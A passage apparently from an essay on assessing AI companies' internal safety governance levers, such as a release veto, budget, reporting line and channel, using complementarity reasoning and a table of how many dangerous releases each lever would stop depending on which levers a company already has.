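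This counts against using Siggelkow's result as a reason to assume complementarity whenever in doubt. In the three-lever choice, overlooking a real interaction was the worse error, but here exaggerating one is worse. In both cases, it is worth finding out how strong the interaction is before spending heavily, and a wrong guess does less harm when the levers are substitutes. An assessor with limited time should therefore study the veto and the levers likely to complement it before asking whether two kinds of auditor duplicate each other.

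Siggelkow also finds that a system of complements becomes more fragile as the interaction grows stronger, while a system of substitutes can become more stable. In the earlier example, a company with all four levers stops 36 extra releases. It still stops 30 if it loses the channel, but only 13 if it loses the budget.

### Ranking from a named starting point

That company should defend its levers in almost the reverse of the order in which a company with none should want them.

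| What the company already has | Veto adds | Budget adds | Reporting line adds | Channel adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Veto | – | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Veto and budget | – | – | 23 | 6 |
| Budget and reporting line | 28 | – | – | 6 |
| All the other levers | 28 | 23 | 23 | 6 |

Each row correctly ranks the levers for one kind of company, but it is a mistake to publish any row, or an average of the rows, as a general ranking of safety levers. An assessor can estimate a lever's marginal effect for a company that already has certain other levers, and should name those levers beside the estimate.

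Naming the starting point also answers much of the objection about guesswork, because an assessor advising a company that lacks seven levers needs only seven estimates for the next step, not one for each of the 127 possible combinations. If the company is likely to adopt two levers, the assessor should also compare the 21 possible pairs, and if it might adopt three, the 35 possible sets of three. These comparisons still require a lot of judgement, but people who know the company can quickly rule out most of the combinations.

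The entry should also name the outcome and give a range. For example, an assessor might write that the reporting line, at a company with a veto and a budget, would probably stop an additional 10 to 30 of every 100 dangerous releases, and then describe the evidence for each end of the range.

OpenAI already has a committee that can halt a release, but the committee has no staff visible to outsiders. An assessor there would compare what staff would add to the committee's power to halt releases with what the committee would gain from authority over internal tests. The result might be quite different at Google DeepMind, whose framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".
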